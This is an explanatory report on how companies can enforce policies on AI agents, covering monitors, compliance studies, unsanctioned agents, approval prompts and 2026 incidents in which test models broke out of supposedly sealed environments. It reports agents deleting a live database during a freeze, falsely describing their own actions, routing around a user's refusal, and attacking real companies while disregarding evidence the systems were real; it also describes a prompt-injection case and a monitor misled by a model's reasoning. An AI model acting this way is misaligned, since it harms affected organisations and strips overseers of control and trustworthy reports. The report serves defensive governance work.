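- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

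A Honeywell system of the time failed the last two requirements. It confined ordinary programs to their own area of memory, but most of its operating system ran without that restriction. The operating system also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

The same requirements apply to the company's check. If the agent decides whether to call the check, the system doesn't always invoke it. Kaptein and colleagues call this voluntary compliance and warn against mistaking it for governance. If the check runs inside an agent that can write and execute code, it may not be tamper-proof. A reference monitor also has to identify the source of each request, so the company needs to give each agent its own identity.

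The requirement for complete testing is hardest to meet when another AI model does the checking. Such a model can still be useful because some rules require judging a whole conversation, for example to decide whether a customer really agreed to a change. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) added a model that reads the conversation and checks the agent's actions against the policy. In tests on simulated airline tasks with agents based on GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points. A company may reasonably use a model for such judgments and still have simple software block mail to outsiders.

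### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor can't enforce every policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out the limits of a monitor that tracks a program's steps and stops it before a violation. Such a monitor can act only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

The policy must therefore judge each run on its own. Let P(r) mean that a run r obeys the policy. Two further conditions must hold:

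not P(r) ⇒ not P(rs) for every continuation s, if r is finite

not P(r) ⇒ not P(r₁…rᵢ) for some i

The first condition means nothing the program does later can undo a violation. The second means every violation becomes definite after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all these conditions are called safety properties, and they require that some specified bad thing never happens.

Schneider's example of a safety property is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. A monitor enforcing this ban needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it stops any attempt to send in the second state. "Answer every customer eventually" is not a safety property, because the agent could always answer later. "Answer within 24 hours" is one, because the agent violates it at a definite moment. But a monitor that can only stop an agent can't make it answer, so not every safety property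 is enforceable in practice.

A strict ban on revealing anything about customers isn't a safety property. Whether an email reveals something depends on whether it would have been different if the customer data had been different, and the monitor sees only what actually happened. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no external email after reading customer records. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages.

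The company's check is a compromise of this kind, and one of its drawbacks is that it blocked the email to Maria Silva. Schneider points out that a stricter rule always enforces the original one, even if it forbids everything. If a company runs several monitors together, an action must satisfy all of them, so an action that any one of them wrongly blocks stays blocked.

### Judging a sequence of actions

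The support agent may read the customer database and it may email suppliers, but doing one after the other can break the company's rule. Looking at each action separately would not reveal the violation. Kaptein and colleagues have built a formal model around this problem. They call the steps an agent has taken so far its path, and define each policy j as a function

πⱼ(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

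The model calculates the probability that an action would violate the policy from four inputs: the agent's identity and registered details (A), its path (P), the action it proposes (s), and a record shared by all the organization's agents (Σ). Ordinary permissions are a special case that usually depends only on the agent and the type of action. Instructions influence what the agent proposes but don't evaluate the proposal, so they don't fit the model.

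One of the model's example policies covers the company's rule. Each data source has a sensitivity level. When the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the policy scores the action by dividing the highest level the agent has read so far by the maximum level. If the agent has read nothing above level 3 on a scale that ends at 4, any external email scores 0.75 and any internal one scores 0.

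The software can update a few values, such as the highest sensitivity level and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path each time. The shared record is necessary when agents work together, because if one agent reads customer records and passes a summary to another, the second agent's own path doesn't include the database.

The model combines the scores from all policies into an overall probability of violation:

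v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If a second policy gives the email a score of 0.2, the total is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. The organization sets thresholds above which the software pauses or blocks the action. The formula treats the policies as independent, and the total rises as the organization adds policies. Ten policies that each score 0.05 produce a total of 0.40, which might block an action that no single policy would. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend only logging a new policy's decisions at first, before letting it block anything.

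They also define the organization's goal as getting as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations within a budget. If the goal were only to limit violations, the best system would block everything.

The paper reports no experiments. Two of its authors work for Kyvvu, which sells software based on these ideas. The software's scores are severity ratings that nobody has yet compared with actual violations, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that three in four such emails break the rule.

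### Duties, exceptions and conflicts

Many company policies do more than allow or forbid actions. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype, AgenticRei, that also handles obligations, which are duties that arise because an agent was allowed to do something. For example, an agent may install software if it then notifies the head of security. The prototype records the duty with a deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it. It can't make the agent send the notification, but it helps with policies that a monitor can't enforce by blocking actions.

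AgenticRei also handles dispensations, which waive an obligation in particular circumstances, and priorities between conflicting rules. Suppose a company forbids all exports of regulated data but lets its compliance office approve exceptions. AgenticRei has an explicit rule for which of the two takes precedence, whereas in a simpler system the outcome may depend on the order in which they are listed.

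A rule can also cover a whole category of data. A ban on reading health data applies to genetic test results once someone has classified them as health data. In a system that lists each type separately, any type left off the list is unprotected, and the company gets no warning. A category rule would still not have protected the example company's unlabelled spreadsheet, because someone has to classify each source.

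Joshi and colleagues also want to prevent "authority creep", in which staff gradually relax an agent's limits until it has far more power than anyone decided to give it. They make each limit part of the policy, so raising it requires a policy change that auditors can find. Decisions took less than 10 milliseconds in preliminary tests, so speed is unlikely to be a problem. But the prototype only simulates checking credentials, and they have not yet connected it to agents in real use.

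### How well agents follow written rules

Companies need technical controls largely because agents don't reliably obey their instructions. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. A "code and action freeze" was in force, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. But it could still change the live database, so the freeze worked only if the agent obeyed it.

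Tom's Hardware reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases "to prevent this categorically". The separation limits what the agent can reach instead of giving it a firmer instruction. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had wrongly told him that the recovery function would not work. One incident can't show how often agents break rules, but it does show that an agent's account of what it has done may be wrong.

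*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested more systematically whether agents follow instructions about how to do a task. The 13 experiments comprised 2,031 sessions with models that newer ones have since replaced, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, six models had to check 50 files and could open them one at a time or process them in a batch. Shin compared the models' promises with logs of their actions. The models usually said they would work through the files individually, but none did so in any of 60 sessions.

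However, that result comes from sessions with the plain prompt "check these files". When Shin added "do NOT batch read", compliance was 100% for Claude Sonnet 4, 93% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0% for GPT-4o. The headline result of 0% therefore doesn't show that models generally ignore an explicit ban.

Compliance also varied by task. When told to, models recorded reasons for their decisions in 97% of sessions, but they masked personal data before analyzing it in only 4%. Removing the batch tool raised compliance with the file instruction from 0% to 74.7%, so for these models, changing the available tools worked better than relying on the instruction alone. Nine people read only the models' written output, and their majority vote identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. A manager who relies on agents' written reports may also be unable to tell when an agent has complied.

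Shin also argues that such gaps are inevitable, but the proof assumes that training rewards only a model's text, so it doesn't cover models that are also rewarded for what they do with tools. The study has a single author, and some comparisons use only five to ten sessions per model.

A newer benchmark, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), shows how much depends on where an agent encounters a rule. It tested 12 recent open models as agents in simulated organizations, where they could complete each task only by breaking a rule. The rule appeared either in an internal document that the agent had to consult or in the user's instruction. In some runs, the researchers also told the agent to keep going until it finished, and software prompted it to continue when it stopped.

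| Share of runs with a violation | Rule in an internal document | Same rule in the user's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure to finish | 32.2% | 4.7% |
| Pressure to finish | 43.6% | 8.5% |

When agents were under pressure to finish, 98.3% of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on their screen. A company that gives its agents access to the policy handbook therefore can't assume that they will follow it. Moving a rule into the instruction greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

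Individual models varied widely around these averages. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 violated document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the wording of the policy. The rates don't measure how often agents break rules in ordinary work, where tasks and rules usually don't conflict. Lee and colleagues did not test closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

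Earlier actions can also mislead an agent. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of 13 small models on rules that their prompts did not state. A single correct action in the history could lead a model to repeat that action where a rule forbade it. For example, a permitted deletion could lead it to delete a file under a legal hold.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tests 19 current models on 41 workplace tasks. In one task, a comment says the company has approved a 20% credit for a customer, but the staff's own record shows it has not. Across all tasks, 40% of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer contained a violation. That figure overstates how often the models did something forbidden, because it also includes false statements, and the most common violation was a false claim about an action or record.

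Yu and colleagues compared written instructions with automatic checks. They gave a simulated airline's policy to an agent based on Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model that companies can run on their own computers. Of the agent's calls that changed a record, 66.3% violated the policy, or 36.8% on a more permissive reading of the rule about customer confirmation. Adding automatic checks reduced the 66.3% to 2.6%. For a simulated retailer, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Task success improved or stayed about the same, so the checks did not reduce violations by preventing useful work. A stronger model would probably commit fewer violations without the checks, so the benefit might be smaller.

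### How common checks on actions are

Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) asked 1,253 security and IT professionals how their organizations mainly enforced their AI security policies. The largest group, 31%, relied on people to follow written rules. Another 23% blocked violations in real time, 20% scanned for them afterwards, 15% used controls on employees' devices, and 11% had no policies or didn't enforce them.

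Those answers cover all uses of AI, including employees uploading files to chatbots. Far fewer organizations could control agents. Only 9% could reliably prevent a risky action by an agent, 24% could prevent some such actions, 35% would see them only in the logs, and 32% could not see what agents did. So at least 14% of respondents relied mainly on blocking violations in real time but could not reliably stop an agent. An executive who hears that the company has "real-time enforcement" could easily assume that it covers agents too.

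The 33% who could stop at least some actions are close to the 34.2% in EMA's survey who checked an agent's authorization when it attempted an action. Not everyone in the other 67% was exposed to the danger, since 44% of respondents said their organizations prohibited autonomous agents or only experimented with them.

The report presents some of its results too pessimistically. It claims that 91% of organizations discover what an agent did only afterward, but this includes the 24% that can prevent some actions. It also says that only 7% enforce their policies in real time, although 23% reported doing so. The 7% chose an answer about "proactive governance" that didn't mention real time. Netskope, which supported the research, sells real-time enforcement.

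A filter may also protect less than it seems to. In the same survey, 46% said their filters would usually miss sensitive content after an AI had reworded it. Tracking which data an agent has read avoids this weakness, provided someone has labelled the data.

### Can a check create false comfort?

A company that installs a check may trust it more than it should. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* argues that most companies control the systems around an agent but not the reasoning that can turn permitted actions into a forbidden result. In one example, an agent with permission to read individual customer records opens 200 of them and compiles a database that no employee would be allowed to export. In another, five agents each obey a limit of one message per customer per day, and the same customer receives five messages in a day.

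Better checks on actions could catch both problems. To catch the first, a check needs a count of the records an agent has read. To catch the second, it needs a count shared between agents, like the shared record in Kaptein and colleagues' model. These examples are an argument only against checks that judge each action in isolation.

Another of Forrester's examples is harder to address. A user asks an agent for the cheapest cloud provider that meets the company's requirements. While researching, the agent starts to give more weight to speed and recommends a provider that costs 40% more. Every action was permitted, so there was nothing to block. A check can enforce only rules about actions, and "do what the user meant" is very hard to express as such a rule.

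Joshi and colleagues accept that their system doesn't protect an agent's reasoning. This matters less for the customer data rule than for the cloud recommendation, because a check that recognizes a forbidden email will block it regardless of why the agent wrote it. Forrester describes products that control the reasoning by doing the planning themselves and leaving the agent only to carry out approved steps, but this removes much of the reason for buying an agent.

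Checks can slow an agent down and block legitimate actions. Simple checks take milliseconds or less, but when Yu and colleagues rebuilt the conversation-reading checker from *PolicyGuard*, their simulations took 74% longer with it. Wrong blocks are a bigger problem. On 16 ordinary banking tasks, the agent's success rate was 79.2% without Yu and colleagues' own checks and 70.8% with them, although this difference could be due to chance. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only on the bill. The policy allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that were in the transaction history, so the check blocked a legitimate payment.

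Wrong blocks can also make a check look more useful than it is. Suppose the support agent sends 2,000 legitimate emails a month and attempts 10 forbidden ones. If the check wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate emails and catches 90% of the forbidden ones, it will block 40 legitimate emails and 9 forbidden ones. If the company then reports all 49 to its board as prevented leaks, it will overstate the benefit more than fivefold. Employees who see that about four in five blocks are mistakes might also press the company to loosen the check or switch it off.

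The company can find many wrong blocks in advance by replaying recorded work through the check, as Yu and colleagues did, because employees can tell that the blocked work was legitimate. Replay is less useful for finding violations that the check misses, because someone must already have recognized them as violations.

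## Agents and permissions the policy does not reach

Some of the example company's agents never send their mail through the check because nobody at the company has listed them. Others sent their mail through it when the company approved them, but have since gained a tool or permission that bypasses it.

### How agents end up outside the inventory

Okta's *Enterprise AI Index* recounts that consumers took up ChatGPT immediately after its release in November 2022, while companies adopted it more slowly, so employees used personal accounts for work. If a salesperson gives a customer list to an agent on a personal account, the company's controls don't cover that agent. The company also has no evidence of what happened, because the record is in the salesperson's account.

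A policy can also fail to cover AI that is added to software the company already uses. Suppose the supplier of the company's calendar program adds an assistant that reads and answers invitations. The inventory lists the program only as a calendar, and the company approved it before the assistant existed. The assistant sends its replies from the supplier's servers, so they never go through the mail check.

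A script, a short program that an employee writes to save time, can become an agent once it calls an AI model and acts on the answer. It often runs with the employee's own password or key, so the database log misleadingly attributes everything it does to the employee. A control that applies only to agents then fails to cover the script because it cannot detect that an agent is acting.

Agents can also create other agents, as Okta notes. If the support agent reads customer records and starts a helper to write to the supplier, a mail check that keeps a separate record for each agent will let the email out. A record shared between agents, as in Kaptein and colleagues' model, would avoid this design failure. Updating the inventory weekly wouldn't help, because the helper may exist for only a few minutes.

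When a pilot project ends, the agent's credentials (the passwords and keys that give it access) may stay valid. The team deletes the agent from the inventory, which then lists the organization's agents correctly but omits a key that still opens the customer database. Any limits built into the agent are gone, and nobody is monitoring the account because it is supposed to be unused. The unused accounts that auditors found at defense contractors show that the problem is older than agents.

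Anyone who holds a valid key can use it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, and it does not describe the key as a leftover.

Credentials that expire quickly reduce this danger, because a forgotten one soon stops working. Aona (2026), a vendor of AI risk software, reports that in August Okta released a sign-on system for agents that replaces permanent keys with short-lived ones. But Aona points out that a company must register an agent before the system can govern it. The system therefore can't find agents that the company hasn't registered.

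### What companies report about unsanctioned agents

The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025 for Zenity, which sells security software for agents. In the survey, 54% of organizations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents (*Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents*, 2026).

That range is very wide, and respondents could count only the agents they knew about. The alliance's survey for Token suggests that many companies have agents they haven't discovered. But a security team may know about an agent it never approved, so an unsanctioned agent isn't necessarily unlisted.

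Many agents also had no clear owner. Only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The largest group, 34%, said that between 26% and 50% did. Missing owners weaken even a working control. When the company's mail check blocks an email, it alerts the agent's owner, so nobody investigates if the agent has no owner.

The survey also found that agents exceeded their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes" at 53% of organizations, while 8% of respondents said this never happened, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Zenity's chief executive described violations as routine for nine in ten organizations, but that figure includes everyone who didn't answer "never", including any who rarely saw a violation or didn't know.

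An agent can exceed its intended permissions while staying within the ones it actually has. Suppose a manager wants the support agent only to read customer records, but an engineer gives it an account that can also delete them. If the agent deletes a record, the manager sees a violation, but the database raises no alarm because the command was authorized. Some of the 53% may therefore reflect mistakes in turning rules into permissions more than disobedience by agents.

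Such mistakes do more damage when the response is slow. In the same survey, 58% said detection and response took five hours or longer, and the support agent could send many emails in that time.

Only 31% of the organizations in the alliance's survey had formally adopted a policy on agents, while 98% of the large US companies in EY's survey had an AI governance policy. The alliance's survey was done about a year earlier and included organizations of various sizes, which may explain much of the difference. But EY also asked about AI in general, and a policy written for chatbots may have no rules for agents, which act on their own.

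Like Token, Zenity paid for its survey and helped write the questions.

### What sign-on records show

Usage records avoid some of the problems of surveys. Okta's index uses anonymized records from more than 20,000 organizations whose employees sign in to their applications through Okta. It covers 109 AI products, tools and brand names from June 2022 to June 2026.

By June 2026, most of the enterprise customers used more than one AI platform. The share with a single provider had fallen by 1.2 percentage points since May. Among the alliance's respondents, only 5% used a single agent platform, and 43% used four or more. Each platform may have its own settings, logs and list of agents, so a company that wants one complete inventory has to combine them.

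The index also suggests how much AI may arrive inside existing software. Anthropic had more accounts than any other newer AI company, but fewer than half as many as Microsoft 365 and less than a tenth as many monthly users. However, a sign-on record shows that someone opened Microsoft 365, but not whether they used its AI features.

Okta's records can't show how many agents are unlisted. An application appears in them only if employees reach it through the company's sign-on system, so personal accounts and scripts with their own keys are missing. Okta also excluded models that companies use through cloud platforms. A rise in recorded use could mean that employees are using more AI or that they have moved from personal accounts to official ones. Okta thinks the business versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini made some hidden use visible.

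Aona, citing Akamai, reports that 47.11% of enterprise AI conversations never reach a company's identity systems. If that is right, a company that relies on sign-on records misses nearly half of its AI conversations. But the figure doesn't measure the share of agents that go unrecorded. An unlisted agent could change a database all night without adding to the count, while one employee's harmless chatbot use could add fifty conversations in a day.

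### Boundaries that change after approval

A company can list an agent, connect it to the check and configure it correctly, and still lose control of it later. Snook (2002) described the general mechanism in *Friendly Fire*, a study of a 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets patrolling northern Iraq shot down two American helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. He attributed the accident partly to practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure", which in his account can lead to disaster without anyone behaving strangely.

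*Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, an article on patient safety, explains why nobody corrects such departures. When staff omit a step and nothing bad happens, the shortcut becomes normal. The absence of accidents then encourages the next shortcut, even if the margin of safety has shrunk.

Snook was writing about people's habits, so the idea applies to software only by analogy. An agent's limits can change even while everyone follows the written procedure, and a single update can change them overnight. But settings are easier to check than habits, because a program can compare them with the approved version every day.

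In the example company, the mail check allows any action that uses a tool listed as internal-only. Suppose the list correctly includes a file-sharing tool in March, when only employees can open the files. In June, the tool's supplier adds links that let anyone open them. The policy, the list and the check have not changed, and the company still has perfect test results from March, but the agent can now put the customer spreadsheet where outsiders can read it.

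Permissions and networks change in similar ways. An engineer may give the agent temporary access to billing records and forget to remove it, or move the agent to a new server that allows connections the old one blocked. A new model may try tools that the previous one never used and expose an existing gap.

How long a gap lasts depends largely on how often someone looks for it. Suppose that in any month there is a 3% chance that a change opens a particular boundary, and that every review finds and closes the gap. With yearly reviews, the chance that the boundary is open when the reviewer arrives is

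1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 0.31

or 31%. On average, it would be open for about 16% of the time. Monthly reviews would reduce that to about 1.5%.

### Sealed test environments that were open to the internet

In 2026, several leading AI companies discovered that a boundary they relied on did not exist. Before releasing a model, these companies test how well it can carry out cyberattacks, often in a simulated network that is supposed to have no internet access. They hire outside firms, including Irregular, for some of the tests.

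Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during such tests. Irregular had built the test environments. Each model was asked to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target and was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. One model attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

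This may not have been drift, because neither company's account indicates that the isolation was ever in force. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the failure to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that some tests need internet access to be realistic, which may have made such a misunderstanding easier. The rule was not turned into a control, because nobody had made sure that the connection was closed as the instructions described.

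The false statement may even have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to think the real systems they found were simulated. In July, Anthropic thought this largely explained their behavior. By September, it had concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the most serious incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so the models' own judgment was not a reliable second safeguard.

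The earliest of the four incidents took place in January, and neither company knew about the open connection until late July. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. It had found three incidents by the next day. The two affected organizations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which came to light in August when staff were gathering more records for METR to review. A wider search of about 481 million records then found no other cases as serious.

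So the evidence had been in the logs for months, and finding most of it took a day once someone looked. Sampling the logs might not have been enough. The July review covered 141,006 test runs, of which six were involved in the three incidents. If someone had examined a random tenth of the runs, the chance of including at least one of those six would have been

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

or 47%. The reviewer would also have had to recognize a real attack among thousands of simulated ones. Irregular makes a similar point about monitoring software, which tends to flag the attacks that models are supposed to carry out. Testing the connection is much easier, because an open connection is there to find whether or not a model has used it.

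Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. The table lists the main changes Anthropic has made to its own cybersecurity tests and asked its testing partners to adopt.

| Safeguard | What was in force | What Anthropic asks for now |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | An open connection that the instructions described as closed | No internet access by default, verified before every evaluation |
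| Limits on the task | No limits on where to look for the secret information | Permitted targets and actions stated in every prompt |
| Monitoring | Mostly automated review of a sample of runs afterwards | Continuous monitoring that alerts a person and ends a run that breaks the limits |

Partners should phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the model has no access. If the configuration fails to block access, the claim becomes false, but the instruction still applies.

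The new monitoring needs testing too. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reviews records after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A separate monitor that can block actions in real time caught the behavior reliably in Anthropic's tests.

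Other laboratories had the same problem. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a Meta model internet access. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google's model gained access to three companies' systems during a test in May. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant laboratories in late July, so Google's incident also went unnoticed for about two months. The public learned of it on 18 September.

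The laboratories in these cases all used the same tester, Irregular, so the cases don't show that several laboratories independently made the same mistake. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) adds OpenAI to the list of Irregular's affected customers. Irregular traces the disclosures to a single test scenario, in which the fictional company's name turned out to match a real web address, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. If Anthropic is right, the problem was wider than one badly chosen name.

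Irregular normally checks that a fictional name is unused, and says it overlooked this one. But a test can also become unsafe without anyone changing it, because someone may register the name after the check. Irregular therefore now wants to review names before each run.

By the end of August, METR, which also tests advanced models, had found no evidence that agents had attacked outsiders during its evaluations. This was only an initial scan, but it suggests that testing does not inevitably lead to such incidents.

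### What the incidents mean for ordinary companies

Expertise and effort did not prevent this error. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. But an outside firm's test environment remained open. By Anthropic's own account, the work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

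The harm in these tests is a poor guide to what would happen outside them. The laboratories instructed the models to attack a target and ran them without the safeguards that come with released models. The affected runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each and were among many thousands that the laboratories carried out. Anthropic considers the same behavior unlikely in ordinary use. The example company's support agent has no instruction to break into anything, so an open connection would more likely lead to a leaked spreadsheet than to an attack on another company.

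The underlying mistake could happen at almost any company that runs agents on a supplier's systems. The company may assume that the supplier has closed a connection, while the supplier assumes that the company wants it open. To find out whether it is open, someone has to try to reach a harmless outside address from every machine the agent can use, and repeat the test after each change.

An ordinary company might also take longer to discover the mistake. Anthropic could reconstruct what had happened because it had kept detailed records of its models' actions. In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 32% of respondents could not see anything their agents did, so they would have had no such records to search.

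## When a rule requiring human approval protects

Over a third of the companies in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token require a person's approval when an agent exceeds its scope. A rule requiring human approval for an agent's important actions is easy to write, and nobody has to label data or list tools first. It also gives the decision to someone with common sense. But the approver can protect the company only under conditions that the rule doesn't create.

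### What an approval depends on

Suppose the example company requires an employee to approve every email its support agent sends outside the company, and the agent asks to send the customer spreadsheet to the supplier. The rule helps only if the request reaches an employee who has enough time, information and competence to judge it. If the employee can't refuse, or the agent doesn't wait for the answer, the company is only monitoring the agent.

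Many requests for approval never reach a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command, but users can turn these prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. About 43% of command-line users had a rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python without asking. Since a program can do almost anything, such a rule gives the agent nearly general permission.

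Other requests reach a person but don't show what the command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but someone who approves it also approves whatever code the file contains.

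Even an exact description of the action may not be enough for an approver to recognize a violation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note get the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

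Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. People who saw only a short description approved 55% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. Another group also saw the user's original instruction, the file's history and a statement of the combined effect. They approved only 24% of the unsafe requests, but took a median of 33 seconds.

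The power to refuse may also exist in policy but not in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a 2020 example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust students' grades, and about 40% received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked.

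An agent may also get around a refusal. One user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent then continued with another approach. The user couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If the employee refuses the email with the spreadsheet, the agent might put the same file in a shared folder, so a refusal has to cover the result as well as the particular action.

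### Green's case against relying on oversight

Governments relied on human approval of algorithmic decisions before companies had AI agents. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, policies and other documents about algorithms, such as ones that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasized that officials could use their own discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official sign every result.

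Green concluded from earlier research that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. They often follow wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they tend to make the outcome worse. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and make it easier to adopt a system that people should have rejected. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, had doubts about the accuracy of a risk score used in sentencing but allowed judges to consult the score because they were free to disregard it.

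Oversight can also shift the blame to people with little power over the system. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen to use the system and he had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that people can oversee a particular algorithm, and to get public approval, before they adopt it.

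The argument applies only partly to AI agents. A judge can't check a prediction about reoffending on the day of the decision, but an employee who opens the spreadsheet can see at once that it lists customers, so approving an action against a clear rule is easier than correcting a forecast. However, a board could still accept a risky agent because "a person approves everything", and the employee who approved the action would be the obvious person to blame.

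### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

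The share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% when the suggestion was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists it fell less, from 82% to 46%, but more than half of their ratings were still wrong. These percentages don't carry over directly to real clinics, because the researchers made up the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong.

Training may not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They could consult ChatGPT about fictitious patients, and the researchers inserted serious errors into its answers for one group. That group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

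The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when this took extra work. Refusing an approval prompt also often takes more work than approving it. The employee can approve the email with one click, but if they refuse, they have to find another way to answer the supplier.

People don't always defer to machines, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. So a reviewer who refuses many requests isn't necessarily careful, and may be blocking legitimate work while still approving some dangerous requests.

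### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Users may approve so many because most requests are harmless, or because they have stopped reading them. Anthropic thinks many click through by reflex, and points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the comparison doesn't show how many dangerous commands they miss.

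The approval rate doesn't show which of the two explanations is correct. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all requests, and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. Testers can tell these reviewers apart by submitting requests they have deliberately made dangerous, since the perfect reviewer would refuse all of them and the other would refuse none. Testers also need to measure the refusal rate on harmless requests, because a reviewer who refuses everything would also refuse every dangerous request.

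Anthropic had a research vendor run such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, which can replace the prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the testers had simply not understood the commands, the rate would probably have stayed flat, so the decline suggests that they paid less attention as they saw more prompts. But even the early rate was low, so fatigue explains only part of the failure.

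Anthropic sells the alternative that performed better, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than ordinary users do. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The test is good evidence that routine prompts provide weak protection, but the rate may differ from 13.6% for an employee protecting the company's own customers.

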